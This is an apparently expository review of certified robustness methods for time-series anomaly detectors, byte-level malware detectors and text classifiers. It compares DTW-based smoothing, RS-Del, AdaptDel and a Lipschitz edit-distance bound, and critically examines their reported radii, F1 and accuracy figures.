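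The guarantee also holds only for DTW with the chosen window, although the paper's general definition of DTW doesn't include a window. The experiments use a window of 4, so a pulse that moves by five steps falls outside the envelope, and the certificate may not cover it even though its unrestricted DTW distance from the original is 0.

### What the detectors gained

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets, with windows of 50 steps and $\sigma = 0.5$. These are some of their results before any attack. The certified share is the percentage of windows with a radius above zero. The published radii come from the faulty formula, so they are probably too large.

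| Data | Detector | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Mean printed radius | Certified share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR-1 | COUTA | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69.43 |
| Water | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.189 | 99.46 |
| Water | TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 0.120 | 99.07 |
| Swan | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.013 | 10.56 |
| Credit cards | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.86 |

Smoothing raised F1 in 13 of the 24 combinations and lowered it in 11. The average barely changed, but F1 fell sharply in some combinations, such as TimesNet on the water data. A certificate guarantees that a detector's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. The detector in the credit card row has the highest certified share of all 24, but it either misses nearly all fraud or flags it among a large number of false alarms.

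Some printed radii also look too large for 1,000 noisy copies. At the stated confidence level, even unanimous agreement among the copies supports an estimate of $q$ no higher than 99.3 per cent. That limits $r$ to 1.23 at $\sigma = 0.5$, and the DTW radius can't exceed $r$. Yet the paper reports maximum radii between 2.24 and 2.35 for three combinations. Proving those would take millions of copies, so either these runs used other settings or the radii are wrong.

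More noise increases the radii but lowers F1. On UCR-1, raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2.0 tripled COUTA's mean printed radius to 0.541 and lowered F1 from 0.949 to 0.821. Certificates are rarer for longer series and wider warping windows. On server data, 82.75 per cent of 50-step series had a certificate with a warping window of 2, but only 33.33 per cent of 200-step series did with a warping window of 10.

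Liu and colleagues attacked three versions of the COUTA detector: one undefended, one with a defence certified only for Euclidean distance, and one with their own defence. The gain of up to 18.7 per cent in F1 reported in the abstract comes from the test with DTW-AR at a budget of 1.0.

| Data | No defence | Euclidean defence | DTW defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
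| Servers | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The gain is 18.7 percentage points on UCR-1. Robustness to one kind of change did protect against another here, since the Euclidean defence raised F1 under a DTW attack on three of the four datasets, including by 68 points on UCR-1. But this protection is not certified, because the attack's budget was at least five times the mean certified radius on each dataset.

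The lead over the Euclidean defence isn't evidence for the DTW certificate either. Converting $r$ to $e$ happens after the detector's decision and doesn't change it, and the same smoothed detector also has a Euclidean certificate. The lead must come from other differences between the two defences, such as using a median instead of a mean. On the Mars rover data, the defended detector had a higher F1 under attack (0.784) than without an attack in the main results (0.706). The best possible attack can't raise F1 above its normal level, so either the settings differed or the attack was weak.

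### How random deletion protects against edits

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) smooths a string classifier by deleting each symbol with probability $p$, classifying what is left, and returning the most common answer over many repetitions. Gaussian noise can't be used on strings, because adding 0.3 to a byte or a word has no meaning.

Suppose an attacker substitutes $r$ symbols. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is exactly what would have remained of the original. At most a share $1 - p^r$ of the votes can therefore change. If the winning class had a share $\mu$ of the votes, it keeps at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$. For two classes it still wins if this is at least one half, which gives a certified radius of

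$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The same radius covers any mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions, although the defence only deletes symbols. If the attacker inserts symbols, the random deletion may remove them. If the attacker deletes symbols, the random deletion might have removed the same ones from the original.

The certified radius is larger when the attacker is known to have fewer operations. With $p = 0.99$ and 95 per cent of the votes, the certificate covers 59 edits of any kind, 63 if the attacker can only insert and 229 if the attacker can only delete. An insert-only rule, like the one for the author of a malicious program, therefore helps the defender little here.

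Huang and colleagues tested the method on a malware detector that reads programs as sequences of bytes. Without smoothing, the detector was right 98.9 per cent of the time. The last column gives the radius for unanimous votes, calculated from the formula.

| Deletion rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.1 | 6 | 6 |
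| 95 | 97.8 | 13 | 13 |
| 99 | 98.1 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5 | 96.5 | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9 | 83.7 | 688 | 692 |

The median is at or just below the maximum in every row, so for most files the radius depends on the deletion rate and hardly at all on the model's confidence. It is remarkable that the detector still works with 99.5 per cent of each file deleted, though this may be due as much to the dataset as to the method. On a second dataset, accuracy fell from 98.9 to 86.9 per cent at a lower deletion rate of 99 per cent.

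A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06 per cent of a typical file in the first dataset, which is small but not negligible. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written malware rules and found that in 83 per cent of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with edits of that size. Checking every possible edit of 128 bytes would take over $10^{308}$ queries to the model, while smoothing takes about a thousand.

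Real attackers can edit more than 137 bytes. When Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, four produced examples well beyond the certified distance. The smoothed detector still resisted four of the six attacks better than the original did. For one attack with no previously known defence, the rate of successful evasion fell by 20 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that certifies robustness only to substitutions. At equal smoothing rates, their method certified more files at every radius, even though it covers a larger set of changes.

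### Longer texts and exact guarantees

A single deletion rate suits some lengths better than others. Deleting 90 per cent of a 20-word message leaves two words, while a 500-word review still has 50. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the rate with the length $n$ of the text:

$$p(n) = \max\left(p_{min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

so that longer texts keep about $k$ words on average. If $k$ is 23, a review of 230 words loses 90 per cent of its words and one of 460 words loses 95 per cent. The earlier proof no longer applies, because an attacker who inserts a word also changes the deletion rate, so they derive a new bound that allows for different rates before and after the attack.

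On four text datasets, the mean certified radius was on average over 50 per cent larger than for earlier methods, and accuracy without an attack fell by at most 2 points. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a review of 230 words with a vocabulary of 50,000, that is only about five more edits, because each edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

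Both deletion methods give guarantees that hold with high probability. In *AdaptDel* the confidence level is 95 per cent, so up to one certificate in twenty could be wrong. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) give a deterministic guarantee in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. They prove that a single edit can change the gap between the scores of two classes by at most $G$, so if the winning class leads by a margin $g$, the decision is safe for at least $\lfloor g/G \rfloor$ edits. With a margin of 2.5 and $G = 1$, it is safe for at least two edits.

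The method finds $G$ by multiplying the largest amounts by which each layer of the network can stretch a difference. The inner layers process lists of numbers, so the method compares these lists using a version of edit distance in which inserting or deleting an entry adds that entry's size to the distance. The method requires only one pass through the model, but the proof works only for convolutional networks. On news articles, the model gave the right topic, with a proof that no single character edit could change its answer, for 38.80 per cent of texts. For two edits, the figure was 13.93 per cent.

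| Method | One edit changes | Guarantee | Works for | Reported strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del | A byte | Probable | Any model | Median radius of 137 bytes at 96.5% accuracy |
| AdaptDel | A word | Probable | Any model | Mean radius over 50% larger than earlier text methods |
| Lipschitz bound | A character | Certain | Convolutional networks | 13.93% of texts proven correct at two edits |

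The radii aren't comparable across rows. Replacing one long word counts as a single edit for AdaptDel but may take ten character edits, and changing 137 bytes affects a tiny part of a program but would rewrite a short message.

### When a guarantee covers too much

A larger certified set isn't always better, because some of the sequences in it may have a different correct label. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues point out that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat". A sentiment model with a certified radius of one word around "He likes cat" must give all three sentences the same label, so the certificate, though valid, guarantees that at least one label is wrong.

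DTW certificates have the same problem when timing matters. A certificate with any radius above zero covers every change that leaves the DTW distance at zero, so a detector that certifies a regular heartbeat as normal must also classify an irregular one as normal if each beat stays within the warping window. Byte edits to malware are less of a concern because most altered versions either still do harm or no longer run.

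One remedy is to certify a smaller set of changes that better preserve the text's meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths a text by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones, so its certificate covers only word replacements. If the list of similar words is good, "likes" is never replaced with "hates". But the certificate doesn't apply if a spammer inserts an extra word.
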